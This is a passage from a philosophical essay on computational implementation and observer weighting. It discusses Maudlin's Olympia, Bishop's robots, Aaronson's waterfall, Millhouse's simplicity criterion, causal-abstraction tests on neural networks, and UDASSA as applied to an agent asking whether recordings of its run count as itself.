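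4. Fix a float at each trough, at the level the water had when Klara got there. Next to it put a complete copy of Klara, frozen in the state Klara was in at that moment by a block of wood between its gears, and chain the block to the float. As the arm passes, it unlatches the float. If the water is not at the expected level, the float moves and pulls out the block, the copy takes over the run, and another chain stops the arm.

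The third step produces a replay device. Its arm makes every change to the tape that Klara made, but it would do so whatever the troughs contained, so Maudlin thinks that even a believer in the computational theory should deny that the device is conscious. The fourth step turns the device into Olympia. We define Olympia's state as the state Klara had at the trough the arm is passing or, once a copy is running, as the state of that copy. Olympia then does what Klara would have done for any contents of the troughs.

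However, no float moves when Olympia repeats the original run. The copies of Klara stand still, and their gears need not even touch. The arm just travels along the row and the latches open. By the supervenience thesis, if the arm has the toothache with the copies attached, it also has it without them. But according to the computational theory, it has the toothache only with them attached. Maudlin thinks we must reject the computational theory.

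He makes the absurdity plainer with two small changes. In the first, he hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each frozen copy, without touching them. If a float moved now, the gears would jam, so Olympia no longer follows the table for other tapes and the toothache should be gone. In the second, the chains rust a little with each run. Once they are too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache should be gone, although nothing that happens during a run has changed.

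Maudlin argues that a difference in counterfactuals need not be a difference in physical activity, contrary to what a defender might say. If we remove pins from a pinball machine that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, though the removal might change the path of a ball launched differently. He also asks us to suppose that a perfect scanner finds the same neurons firing in the same pattern on two occasions, and that in between someone cut a connection that played no part in either. We would infer that the person had the same experience twice, but the computational theory has to allow that the person was conscious only the first time.

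Maudlin's Olympia argument is distinct from the triviality worry. Klein's *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) notes that Maudlin presupposes that suitable counterfactual requirements rule out trivial implementations, and objects to what those requirements commit us to. Olympia is also much smaller than the exploding system that Chalmers considered, since it needs only about one copy of Klara per step of the run.

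Olympia may not satisfy Chalmers's criterion for automata with parts, though. A Turing machine's internal state and the position of its head are separate components. In Klara, the gears could hold the state, while the head's location gives its position. In Olympia, the position of the arm fixes both, so we cannot change the state without moving the head. A better-designed arm might avoid this problem.

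### Removing the unused branches

Bishop starts from a machine that Alan Turing described in 1950, a wheel that clicks from one of three positions to the next every second unless someone applies a brake. Its transition table has branches, because the next position depends on the brake. If the brake stays off, the wheel can follow only the path 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A car's mileage counter can follow that path too, if we group its readings as Putnam grouped the states of the rock.

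The same is true of any open system and any program. Over a finite period and with a known input, some mapping turns the system's history into the program's trace, the list of states the program goes through on that run. In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop considers Douglas Hofstadter's objection that we can write such a mapping only after the run. He answers that we can run the program again on the same input with the mapping already written.

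Chalmers would say that a trace, the sequence of states in a single run, is not enough. Bishop argues in response that if running a program is enough to produce an experience, going through its trace is too. Suppose a robot, R1, runs a program that gives it an experience of bright red while its camera points at a red square. Bishop removes the paths that R1 did not take, one at a time, until he has a robot, R2, that can only go through one fixed sequence of states. If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must fade or vanish somewhere in the series. But each robot differs from the next only in a sequence of states that neither of them enters. Bishop concludes that R2 sees red just as R1 does. Any rock goes through the same trace as R2, so if running a program were enough to produce experiences, every rock would have them too. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that running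 a program is not enough.

Bishop's argument rests mainly on the premise that states a system doesn't enter during a period cannot affect what it experiences in that period. This premise plays much the same role as Maudlin's supervenience thesis. To get from the last robot to the rock, Bishop also needs the premise that a trace gives rise to the same experience in any hardware and under any mapping. One can accept the first premise and reject the second, because the last robot is still a computer whose memory cells act on one another, while the two halves of a rock with a clock in each don't act on each other in this way.

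The deletions also remove more than unused states. Bishop explains in a note that he replaces each branching transition with a single one that fits the known input. But R1 checked its input during the run in order to take the right branch. Removing that check changes something that happened, whereas removing instructions that the robot never reaches would not. Bishop therefore needs a further reason to think that removing the check makes no difference.

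### What the active parts would do

Bishop adapted his series of robots from Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument, in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time and the experience supposedly stays the same throughout. Bishop reports that Chalmers replied, in their discussions, that the two cases differ. The chips preserve the brain's functional organization, so every system in the series would respond to any input as the original would. Each of Bishop's deletions destroys some of that organization, until the robot "merely acts like a clockwork toy". For Chalmers, a system's causal organization includes the transitions it would make in other circumstances as well as those it actually makes.

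Bishop answers that losing sensitivity to input cannot matter by itself. Suppose the memory that holds the camera's image gets stuck on a picture of a red square. The robot will report red whatever is in front of it, but its program and data are the same as when it really saw red, so its experience should be the same too. This seems right, but the argument doesn't extend to R2. The stuck robot's program would still do something else if the memory held other numbers, whereas R2's would not.

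Other replies deny that Olympia runs the program in the ordinary way. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that the input to a computation must be an active cause of what the machine does. On the original run, the water in Olympia's troughs does nothing to guide the arm, so Olympia isn't computing, and adding copies of Klara doesn't change that. Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

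Klein's *Olympia and Other O-Machines* accepts that Olympia computes but denies that it is a normal Turing machine. The paper classes machines that only reproduce a prepared series of changes with Turing's O-machines, which can get an answer in one step from an "oracle" without working it out. On this view, a machine's basic operations are the most elementary points at which we could intervene in it. The idle copies would make Olympia behave like an ordinary Turing machine on other tapes, but they don't make it one on this tape.

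In an earlier paper, *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) tries to keep both the computational theory and the supervenience thesis. On this proposal, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out. Klein's view does not require idle machinery, and it allows a system to run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them.

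An object can have a disposition even when something else would stop it from showing. A glass packed in foam would not break if we dropped it, but it is still fragile, because fragility is a property of the glass. Similarly, a logic gate that gives a high output only when both inputs are high keeps that disposition if somebody jams a distant part of the machine. On this view, the pieces of metal between Olympia's gears and the rusty chains make no difference, because they don't affect the parts that do the work. The arm has no disposition to respond to the water, so it doesn't run Klara's program, with or without the copies. The view also distinguishes between Bishop's robots. When the input is a red square, a robot that has lost only instructions it never reaches still runs the program, but one that no longer checks its input does not.

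Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's proposal doesn't save the computational theory from Maudlin's and Bishop's objections. The proposal must at least specify how the active parts have to be connected. Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which someone cuts a brain's neurons apart and attaches to each a cartridge that fires it exactly when its neighbours would have. Each neuron is still disposed to fire when stimulated, but none affects any other, so this is another replay. An account based on dispositions can exclude it only by also requiring the parts to activate each other.

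Maudlin comes close to this view himself. He allows that a mind may need a certain program structure, but says the physical activity must then support the counterfactuals directly, which idle clockwork does not do. It remains unclear how few inputs a system can handle and still count as running the program. If one is enough, it is hard to see why the system needs to check its input at all.

### A recording of the agent's own run

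An agent can decide whether a recording of its past run counts as itself without settling whether recordings have experiences. Bishop separates the two questions in his reply to Peter Fletcher, a computer scientist. Fletcher objects that a machine recognizes a string of symbols only if it would have reacted differently to other strings, so passing through the right states is not enough. Bishop allows that this may be true of recognition but insists that experience is different. An agent that observes a lamp and chooses what to do is recognizing something, so Bishop's argument gives it no reason to ignore unused states.

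Maudlin is less willing to separate intelligence from experiences such as toothaches. He grants that intelligence is more like a capacity, and that capacities can depend on idle parts. But we also use our intelligence on particular occasions. Olympia might solve a problem intelligently with the pieces of metal out of the gears, then solve it stupidly with them in place, even though it made the same movements both times. Maudlin finds this hard to believe.

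The idea that unused states matter seems less strange if we compare Olympia to a smoke alarm. In a year without fires, an alarm with a cut wire is as silent as a working one, but only the working one protects the house. It isn't puzzling that this protection depends on a wire that carried no signal. Whether something was choosing or just moving may also depend on idle parts.

Suppose engineers run the agent's code once, with the lamp on, and then replay the recording nine times. If only the sequence of states matters, the agent cannot tell which of the ten instances it is when it sees the lamp. Under the counterfactual criterion, it is certainly the original. The same is true under the dispositional account if the replay device just reads a card, but that account would count a second run on a computer without the unreached instructions as the agent.

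Some decisions are the same whether or not a replay counts as running the agent's computation. Suppose the engineers offer the agent an even bet of one unit that this is the original run, and they also settle the bet in each of the nine replays. If the agent accepts, the original run wins one unit and each replay repeats the acceptance and loses one, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that thinks it could be in any of the ten runs refuses. An agent that is sure it is in the original run also refuses, if it cares about the total and knows about the recording, because accepting would cause the nine losses.

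Whether replays count matters more when the agent asks which world it is in. Imagine two equally likely worlds, one with a single run and the other with a single run and 999 replays. If a world gains probability in proportion to the number of instances in it, the agent should favour the second world by 1,000 to 1 if replays count, and keep even odds if they don't. The question also matters for a world that has the card but never had the run, say because someone punched the holes at random. Under the counterfactual criterion, that world does not contain the agent.

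A whole world can also be a recording. One world program might state a cellular automaton's rule and its starting colours, and another might list the colour of every cell at every moment. Both produce the same history, so no observation can tell them apart. But if we change one cell halfway through and let the programs continue, the first computes later colours from the changed cell, while the second outputs the rest of its list unchanged. By Chalmers's criterion, only the first contains agents. An agent that uses the universal prior has little reason to worry about the second, because that prior favours shorter programs. For a grid of a million black or white cells over a thousand steps, the plain list takes a billion bits, whereas the rule and the starting colours take little more than a million.

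Ignoring unused states altogether would be a much worse policy for the agent. Every rock goes through the trace of the agent's run under some mapping, so the agent would again learn nothing from the lamp. To count recordings but not rocks, the agent needs another way to tell them apart, and the obvious candidate is the mapping. The mapping for a punched card can use the same simple code for every state, while the mapping for a rock may need a separate entry for each moment of the run.

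## A waterfall and a random neural network: how complex may the mapping be?

Anyone who writes a table that maps a rock's states to the steps of a program has to work out those steps first, so the rock adds nothing to what the writer already knew. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) turns this complaint into a criterion. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems take to solve, and Aaronson asks how much the mapping takes to compute.

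### A waterfall that plays chess

Aaronson's example is a natural waterfall such as Niagara Falls. The laws of physics take each of its initial states to a final state, and if the laws are reversible, no two initial states lead to the same final state. Pick n initial states s₁, …, sₙ and let tᵢ be the final state that follows sᵢ. Let σ be any permutation of the numbers from 1 to n. If we label sᵢ with i and tᵢ with σ(i), the waterfall turns i into σ(i). Since σ can be any permutation, we can choose one that represents chess moves, where we might read i as a position and σ(i) as the same position with a good move marked on it.

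This is harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock, because the waterfall gives a good move for all n positions, not just the one that came up. Chalmers would still ask for parts that interact as the parts of a chess program do. Aaronson's objection applies whatever happens inside the water. To choose a move with the waterfall, we need one procedure that turns a position into an initial state and another that reads the move off the final state. The second procedure must determine which move belongs to tᵢ, and nothing in the water helps with that. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about the same time and memory. He can't prove this without a detailed theory of waterfalls. With a chess computer, the procedure that turns the display into a move is trivial and could not play chess alone.

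Someone could describe the waterfall's states in a notation that already includes the good chess moves. Aaronson answers that every computational problem comes with a notation. Factoring a number is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors, but nobody concludes from this that factoring is easy. Likewise, simulating a waterfall in a notation that contains chess moves is a different problem from simulating a waterfall in the ordinary sense.

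We can write the criterion as a bound on two translators. A system runs program A if there are an encoder E and a decoder D such that

D(system(E(x))) = A(x) for every input x,

and E and D belong to a class of procedures too weak to compute A without the system.

Complexity theorists needed the last clause for a purely mathematical reason. They wanted to define the hardest problems among those a computer can solve in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length). If a problem counted as hardest whenever a polynomial-time translator with access to its answers could solve every other problem in the class, then every problem would qualify, because the translator could ignore the answers and do all the work itself. One common remedy limits the translator's working memory to a multiple of the logarithm of the input's length. For an input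 of a million bits, that is about 20 bits, or a few times as many.

The permissive criterion would also let a waterfall decide whether each of n computer programs ever stops, if we label each tᵢ according to whether program i does. Turing proved that no algorithm decides this for every program, but there is no contradiction, because a finite list of the right answers always exists and here the labels supply it. Buechner's *A Critical Examination of Hilary Putnam's Refutation of Computational Functionalism* argues more generally that Searle's account and the triviality arguments disregard the theorems of computability and complexity theory. It also finds that Putnam's theorem contains a modal error, a mistake about what could or must happen. Chalmers's complaint that the rock merely happened to follow the table points to the same kind of error.

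Aaronson's bound has a natural cutoff, since the translator must be weaker than the program. It also hardly depends on the choice of computer, because ordinary computers can simulate one another in polynomial time. But classes such as polynomial time describe how running time grows with the size of the problem, and the agent's code is a single program. Aaronson meets the same difficulty with chess. Perfect play on an 8 × 8 board might take 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is a constant, so the problem counts as easy. Chess is provably hard only when it is generalized to boards of every size. He replies that constants this absurdly large rarely matter in practice. A single problem also belongs to many families, and we must choose one. Testing whether a large number is composite is hard for people, but 432,150 belongs to the family of numbers that end in 0, for which the test is easy. The agent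 could perhaps use the family of its own runs on ever longer series of observations.

### Long tables and short programs

A limit on the decoder's running time also fails to rule out lookup tables. If somebody has already listed good moves for all n positions, the decoder only has to look one up. Such a table is very long, so we could limit the length of the mapping instead.

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) defines an interpretation as a pair of functions. One maps states of the physical system to states of the abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the system, such as pressing a key. Counterfactuals that are true of the machine must have counterparts that are true of the system. Among the interpretations that meet this condition, Millhouse prefers the one with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length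 in bits of the shortest program that produces it. By this measure, the code for the replay device's punched card is a short interpretation, and a rock's million-entry table is a very long one.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, however, so even a rock can have a short mapping to the agent's computation. Suppose the rock contains a clock that is easy to read. The mapping can then be "read the clock, run the agent's code for that many steps, and report the state", which is only slightly longer than the agent's code. The chess waterfall has a similar mapping, because a program that searches every line of play to the end is short, although it would take roughly 10⁶⁰ steps. A lookup table would be much faster but far longer.

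Millhouse discounts an interpretation's complexity by that of the machine, and this catches the second trick. Suppose the agent's code takes 10,000 bits, the rule for reading a laptop's memory takes 500, and the rule for reading the rock's clock takes 300. If the discount is a simple subtraction, the results are:

| System | Length of the mapping | Minus the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 500 | −9,500 |
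| Rock with a clock | 10,300 | 300 |

The laptop's mapping is much shorter than the program, and the rock's is no shorter. Millhouse's criterion is meant for choosing between rival interpretations of one system, so it needs no cutoff, but the agent needs one to decide whether the rock runs its code at all. A cutoff of zero is too strict for simple programs, though it seems natural because it rejects any mapping longer than the program. "Alternate forever" might take 20 bits, and a mapping with two voltage thresholds probably takes more, so a real blinking lamp would fail.

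The mapping's length also depends on the language we write it in. Switching from one universal programming language to another changes every length by at most a fixed constant, the length of a program that translates between them. This constant is negligible for very long programs, but it can easily exceed 10,000 bits. If a language has a one-word name for the rock's mapping, the rock counts as running the agent. Even the laptop fails in a language with a one-word name for the agent's code, because no mapping can make the description shorter. The agent also can't compute Kolmogorov complexity. It can show that a mapping's complexity is at most 500 bits by finding a program of that length, but no algorithm can rule out a shorter one in general.

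### Neither more nor less information

Anderson and Piccinini (2024), in *The Physical Signature of Computation*, look to physics for a limit instead. Their robust mapping account requires physical-computational equivalence, meaning the evolving physical states carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states they correspond to.

The requirement seems to exclude the notepad that ran the push-button lamp. A page listing five presses reveals the button's whole history, whereas the state On reveals only that the number of presses was odd. Putnam's rock appears to fail for the same reason, because its being in region r₃ reveals that the run has reached its third minute, which the state A doesn't reveal.

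The chess waterfall may still meet the equivalence requirement, however. Information in the standard sense measures how many possibilities a state rules out, regardless of how hard it is to work out the answer. A one-to-one labelling preserves it, because a final state tᵢ singles out one position and so does a label that shows the position with a good move. Equivalence alone would then not exclude the waterfall, even though the labels contain the chess, and the account would need another way to do so.

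Because the information must match exactly, this limit needs no arbitrary number or programming language, but it does need a choice of physical states. A transistor that has just switched is slightly warmer than one that hasn't, so a complete description of a laptop also contains more information about the past than its computational state does. The agent would need a rule that ignores this warmth but still counts the old entries in the notepad. Miłkowski has a different objection in *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out*. He is unconvinced by the special role Anderson and Piccinini give to medium-independent properties, those that different materials can share, because such properties exist at every scale.

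### Matching interventions

Researchers who study neural networks have tested limits on mappings by experiment. They can read and change every number in a network, so they can check a claim that it runs a certain algorithm far more thoroughly than anyone could check a brain. Their main tool is causal abstraction, which describes both the network and the algorithm as sets of variables, each computed from others by a rule. An intervention fixes a variable at a value and recomputes the variables that depend on it.

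In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard use a circuit with four inputs. B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, B₂ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ agree. A network runs this algorithm if there is a mapping τ from network states to circuit states, and a mapping ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the circuit, such that

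τ(run of the network after intervention i) = run of the circuit after intervention ω(i).

For example, the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 give B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. If we force B₂ to 1, C becomes 1. The network passes this test if its output changes in the same way when we replace whatever represents B₂ with its value from a run in which the last two inputs were equal.

In the strictest version, each variable has its own set of neurons, much as each component of Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata has its own region. Trained networks rarely fit this, because they spread several pieces of information over the same neurons. So researchers apply a translation, a reversible recoding of a layer's activations, and then split the result into parts. For one network that had learned this equality task, rotating a layer's activations was enough to reveal the circuit.

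The translation gives the mapping new freedom. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes B₁ and then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without computing B₂ separately. Comparing B₁ with the final answer recovers B₂, so the recoding is reversible and the second circuit counts as running the first. But the interventions become strange, because forcing B₁ to 0 in the second circuit requires both changing a value and replacing the rule for the final answer with one that uses only the last two inputs.

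### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation can be any reversible function on each layer, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
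3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm, with at least one neuron per variable in the right order and a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs. The translation recodes a layer's activations so that each number in the new code takes a different value for every input. Any one of these numbers therefore identifies the input and determines the value of any variable. An intervention replaces one number with its counterpart from another run. This usually produces a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run, so the translation can assign it to any unused activations. The proof chooses activations from which the rest of the network produces the output that the algorithm would give after the same intervention.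 The third condition ensures that there are always enough such activations.

The translation therefore contains the algorithm's response to every possible intervention, just as the waterfall's labels contain the chess moves. Chalmers's trivial system had to be larger than the universe because each part recorded all the others. The neural network avoids this problem because a real number has endlessly many digits, so a single neuron can hold the whole record. Actual computers store each neuron's value with a limited number of digits, and it isn't obvious that the theorem matters for them.

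Sutter and colleagues therefore trained translations and tested them on interventions held out from training. They measured how often the network's output after an intervention matched the algorithm's prediction, and compared linear translations with more powerful ones that were small reversible neural networks.

On the equality task, an untrained network with random weights matched the algorithm in more than 80% of tests under the most powerful translation. The results were starker for language models, which had to complete a sentence in which two friends find something and one gives it to the other. The algorithm checks whether the second mention of the giver repeats the first name or the second, and outputs the other name. The models had between 31 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Yet under a powerful translation, models of every size matched the algorithm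 perfectly even with random weights. Under the linear translation, only the fully trained 410-million-parameter model came close to a perfect match.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks on the same task, each to use a different algorithm. The task was to decide whether the second of three pairs matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm tests "first and second" and "second and third", then combines the results with OR. The other tests "first or third", then combines the result with the second pair using AND. From the second layer on, linear translations almost perfectly matched the algorithm each network was trained to use, but matched the other algorithm in only about 75% or 65% of tests, depending on the network. Powerful translations matched both algorithms almost perfectly in both networks.

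An algorithm that just stores the first input scored about 50% under every translation, even the most powerful, which is no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible networks were too small for the complicated function in the proof, since one did fit the algorithm when it had only 1,000 examples to learn. So in practice the translator's size set the limit. They describe deciding how powerful translations may be as a dilemma. Linear translations may miss information that a network uses, while unlimited ones find every algorithm in every network, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled compromise.

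### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition. With even a contrived translation, we can intervene on the network so that it behaves as the algorithm would, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. They think a useful minimal notion of implementation requires nothing more. But under this definition, many true claims of implementation explain very little. A good explanation also predicts what the system will do in new circumstances. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by running the equality circuit, the child should be able to do the same with pairs of arrows.

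The language model experiment supports the idea that a translation should be tested on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested the translations on names that had not occurred in training, they no longer found a match in the random network. The trained network still matched perfectly under the powerful translation and fairly well under the linear one.

For the agent, this suggests a cutoff that depends on evidence. Aaronson describes a theorem by Leslie Valiant about learning from random examples. If a hypothesis from a pool of H candidates fits m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ it is right about at least a fraction 1 − ε of all cases, provided that

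m ≥ (1/ε) ln(H/δ).

About 2¹⁰⁰⁰ mappings can be written in 1,000 bits. To be 99.9999% confident that a given one of them is right in 99% of cases, the agent needs about 71,000 successful tests. Tests can never justify this confidence in a table with a separate entry for every case, because the table grows as fast as the number of tests. The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so it would not have covered the unfamiliar names.

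But the test can't replace a limit on the translator, because a translator that ignores the waterfall and plays chess itself will also be right about new positions. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and task. That is reasonable advice for scientists, but it leaves the agent without a general rule. Linearity, the usual restriction, also depends on the choice of variables. A map that is linear in the neurons' activations may not be linear in their logarithms, and it is unclear what linearity would mean for a grid of coloured cells.

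### Does somebody have to draw the map?

If every limit on the mapping depends on some choice, perhaps computation exists only for those who make the choice. Lerchner (2026) revives this view of Searle's in *The Abstraction Fallacy*. He argues that physics is continuous, and that symbols exist only once an agent with experiences has divided it into a finite set of meaningful states, so computation is a description that depends on this "mapmaker". He concludes that AI can simulate consciousness but can't have it.

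For an agent looking for itself, this criterion is circular in the same way as Searle's. But Lerchner is right that nothing in a voltage marks the boundary between off and on. The reply from complexity is that some ways of dividing up a system take many more bits to specify than others. Two thresholds take a few dozen bits, while a table for a rock may take millions, even if nobody ever writes either of them down. *Computation in Context* (2024) takes an intermediate position. It accepts that systems run computations only relative to a labelling scheme, but argues that there can be good reasons to choose one scheme over another.

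The remaining problem is the choice of language. Aaronson discusses a version of it from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain date and blue afterwards. In a language with the word "grue" but no word for green, "all emeralds are green" becomes the complicated hypothesis. Aaronson compares this to a programming language that lacks multiplication but has a built-in function for 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A sensible programmer would use that function once, to define multiplication, and then forget about it. Aaronson admits that it is a puzzle why some concepts suit the world better than others, but he doesn't think an analysis of language can solve it.

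The agent must already choose a language for measuring the length of world programs, because the universal prior requires one. Measuring mappings in the same language avoids a second arbitrary choice. Agents with different languages may still disagree about borderline systems, but they would disagree about an ordinary rock only if one of their languages had something close to the rock's whole mapping table built in.

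## A universe program and a short program that finds the observer in it

The universal prior gives a weight to any string of bits that a program can print, and such a string can describe a world or an observer. In the late 1990s, on a mailing list about the idea that every possible universe exists, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed applying the prior directly to observers. Hal Finney (2005) set out the proposal in *UD + ASSA*, and it became known as UDASSA, for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption".

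"Universal distribution" is another name for the universal prior. Finney defines the weight of a string as the fraction of all possible programs that make a fixed universal computer print it. If we feed the computer coin flips, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^-L, so a string s has the weight

m(s) = the sum of 2^-L(p) over all programs p that print s,

where L(p) is the length of p. The self-selection assumption connects these weights to experience. Finney divides an observer's life into observer-moments, each too short to contain a noticeable change. We should think of our present moment as a random draw from all of them, in which heavier moments come up more often. To turn a moment into a string, we could scan the brain and write the result in some standard format, as Issa Rice's notes, *UDASSA*, suggest. For an agent that runs on a computer, a copy of its memory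 would do.

Paul Christiano independently reached the same view in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011). He applies the simplicity prior to experiences, so an experience becomes exponentially less likely the more bits it takes to specify the computation behind it. People usually apply the prior to universes instead, and then count the observers in each one.

### One program in two parts

It seems strange to weigh an observer without mentioning a world, but the world comes back in because it shortens the program. Finney suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts. One part runs a universe, and the other, the extraction program, finds the observer in it and prints the observer's state. If w is the universe program and e the extraction program, the pair contributes about

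2^-(L(w) + L(e)).

The extraction program is a bridge hypothesis in Bensinger's sense, but no designer has to write it, because the sum includes every such program. Bensinger also asks how to weigh the complexity of the physics against that of the bridge, and in this sum a bit counts the same in either part.

We can estimate how long the address of a brain would be. The visible universe has room for about 3 × 10⁸³ brains, so it takes about 280 bits to pick out one brain-sized volume. Picking out a tenth of a second from 14 billion years takes another 62. Suppose that the rule for turning the chemistry of neurons into the standard format brings the extraction program to 1,000 bits, and that the laws and starting conditions of the universe take 2,000. Suppose also that the observer's state, compressed by ordinary methods, fills a million bits. There are then at least three ways to print it:

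| What the program does | Universe | Extraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs our universe and reads the brain | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Runs a world of rocks and adds the mind itself | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Prints the state without any world | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The program that reads the brain has 2^999,000 times the weight of the one that starts from the rocks. The rocks help little, since leaving them out makes the program 2,000 bits shorter (last row).

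An extraction program could instead ignore the rocks, run our universe and read the brain there. That takes about 3,000 bits, for a total of 5,000. But the mind then comes from a brain in our universe, not from the rocks, and the weight is still 2^2,000 times smaller than that of reading the brain directly. In general, if a rock holds no information about a mind, any program that "extracts" the mind from it must contain everything needed to generate the mind. The rock world then adds only about 2^-L(w) times the weight the mind has without it.

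The clock trick from Millhouse's criterion also fails because "read the clock and run the agent's code for that many steps" includes the agent's code. Unlike Millhouse's criterion, this one needs no cutoff, because the agent compares the weights of the programs that print its present state, and the rock worlds get a negligible share. When the lamp comes on, programs that print a state with a dark lamp drop out, which is how the agent learns from what it sees.

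### Recordings, and a disk that nobody runs

In another message from 2005, which King (2005) quotes in full, Finney applies the idea to Maudlin's Olympia. Finney thinks we can exclude clocks without Chalmers's counterfactuals, because no short program can use a clock to print an arbitrary computation. A short program can extract the computation from a recording, so a passive replay adds about as much weight as running the computation again. Olympia adds somewhat less than an ordinary machine, since the extraction program has to undo the rearrangement of the troughs. The idle copies of Klara make no difference. Maudlin's contradiction doesn't arise, because the result is a number rather than a yes-or-no answer about whether the machine is conscious.

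This gives the agent the test it lacked, one that counts recordings but not rocks. However, the test counts more things than Finney's examples suggest. Suppose a world contains a disk with the agent's code on it, but nobody ever runs the code. An extraction program can find the disk, read the code and run it for a certain number of steps with the lamp on. This program might be 1,500 bits long, not much longer than one that reads the state from a working computer. By this test, the world with the disk contains the agent almost as much as a world that runs the code.

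The prior ignores running time, as Kolmogorov complexity does, so the extraction program can do the computing itself. Aaronson's limit on the decoder would exclude the disk. We could add a similar limit to the prior by penalizing running time, but that would also penalize universe programs, which take very long to run.

### Is the universe needed at all?

A commenter on Christiano's essay objects that the view favours solipsism, because a description of a universe and a place in it contains more than a description of the mind alone. Christiano accepts that the prior concerns only the subjective state. But the shortest program that prints that state can still run a universe, just as a short program can print a million digits of pi.

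Whether it is the shortest depends on the length of the address. The commenter compares a brain in a vast universe to a book in the Library of Babel, Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, where the directions to a book are as long as the book. For the same reason, a short program that prints every number in turn gives no mind much weight, although it eventually prints a description of every mind. In the example above, an address of 340 bits points to a state of a million bits, so including the universe makes the description much shorter.

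If many-worlds quantum mechanics is right, finding the observer may take a longer program than describing the observer's brain directly. The universe splits into branches whenever a quantum event has several possible results. Specifying a branch takes about one bit for every two-way split, and there have been vastly more splits than a brain has bits. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), Finney concludes that such a universe would give an observer essentially no weight, unless the observer's state somehow occurs in a large share of the branches. A universe with a single random history doesn't save any bits, because its program has to list the random results. The solution Finney finds least unattractive is that quantum results come from a short formula and only look random.

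Christiano is more hopeful that the number of ways to specify an observer in a branch might match the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurement results. If it doesn't, he would tentatively reject this version of the theory.

The commenter also asks whether all of modern physics is implicit in the mind of Socrates. A smaller, cruder world might produce the same thoughts from a shorter program. But its program would have to list many facts about Athens that our physics generates without further instructions, and nobody knows which of the two programs is shorter.

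### Which computer, and which extraction program?

Every universal computer defines its own weights. Finney worries that a coin might be more likely to land heads under one computer's weights and tails under another's, and he hopes someone will find a computer that is obviously the basic one. Christiano knows of no good argument for choosing any particular computer. In the view's favour, LessWrong's *UDASSA* calls its sampling rule universal because it can differ from any other rule only by a limited amount, which depends only on how complicated the other rule is.

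Suppose a 500-bit program can translate between two universal computers in either direction. Switching computers can then change the ratio of two weights by a factor of up to 2^1,000. The rock in the example was behind by a factor of 2^2,000, so it would still have the lower weight. But the switch could reverse a comparison between two people whose addresses differ by a few bits, and with a longer translator even the rock might get the higher weight.

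These small differences have large effects, because an instance of a mind that takes k more bits to locate than another has 2^k times less weight. Rice points out that people near a black hole, or with a giant arrow pointing at them, would then matter more, and that a person's weight would change during a walk in the park. Finney accepts such consequences and counts them as predictions. For example, if people become able to miniaturize or greatly speed up human minds, we should be surprised to find ourselves with such a mind, unless there are enough of them to compensate.

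Sceptics reply that being easy to find does not make anyone more real. Suppose two instances of the agent wake up in rooms 1 and 1,000, and specifying the number 1,000 adds nine bits to the extraction program. The instance in room 1 then has 512 times the weight of the other. Someone offers each instance a bet that wins one unit in room 1 and loses 100 in room 1,000. An agent that cares only about its own winnings values the bet at (512 − 100)/513, or about +0.8, and accepts. The two instances always lose 99 units in total, and the instance in room 1,000 has no reason to expect to be in room 1 other than its room number.

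Uneven weights have the advantage of working even in an infinite universe with infinitely many copies of the agent. The copies can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1, but weights that shrink as addresses get longer can still add up to 1. Christiano considers this a main attraction of the theory, because it can then explain even in an infinite universe why you are probably not a Boltzmann brain, a brain assembled by random fluctuations.

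A deeper doubt is whether anyone can work out what the theory implies. The shortest program may not split neatly into a universe program and an extraction program, and if it does, we don't know what the extraction program looks like. Rice's notes illustrate this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. A fair coin decides whether a sleeper wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), with no memory of any earlier waking. If each of the three wakings takes the same number of bits to specify, a sleeper who has just woken gives heads a probability of 1/3. But if one bit specifies the coin's result and a second bit picks between the two wakings after tails, heads gets 1/2. Rice does not know which is right.

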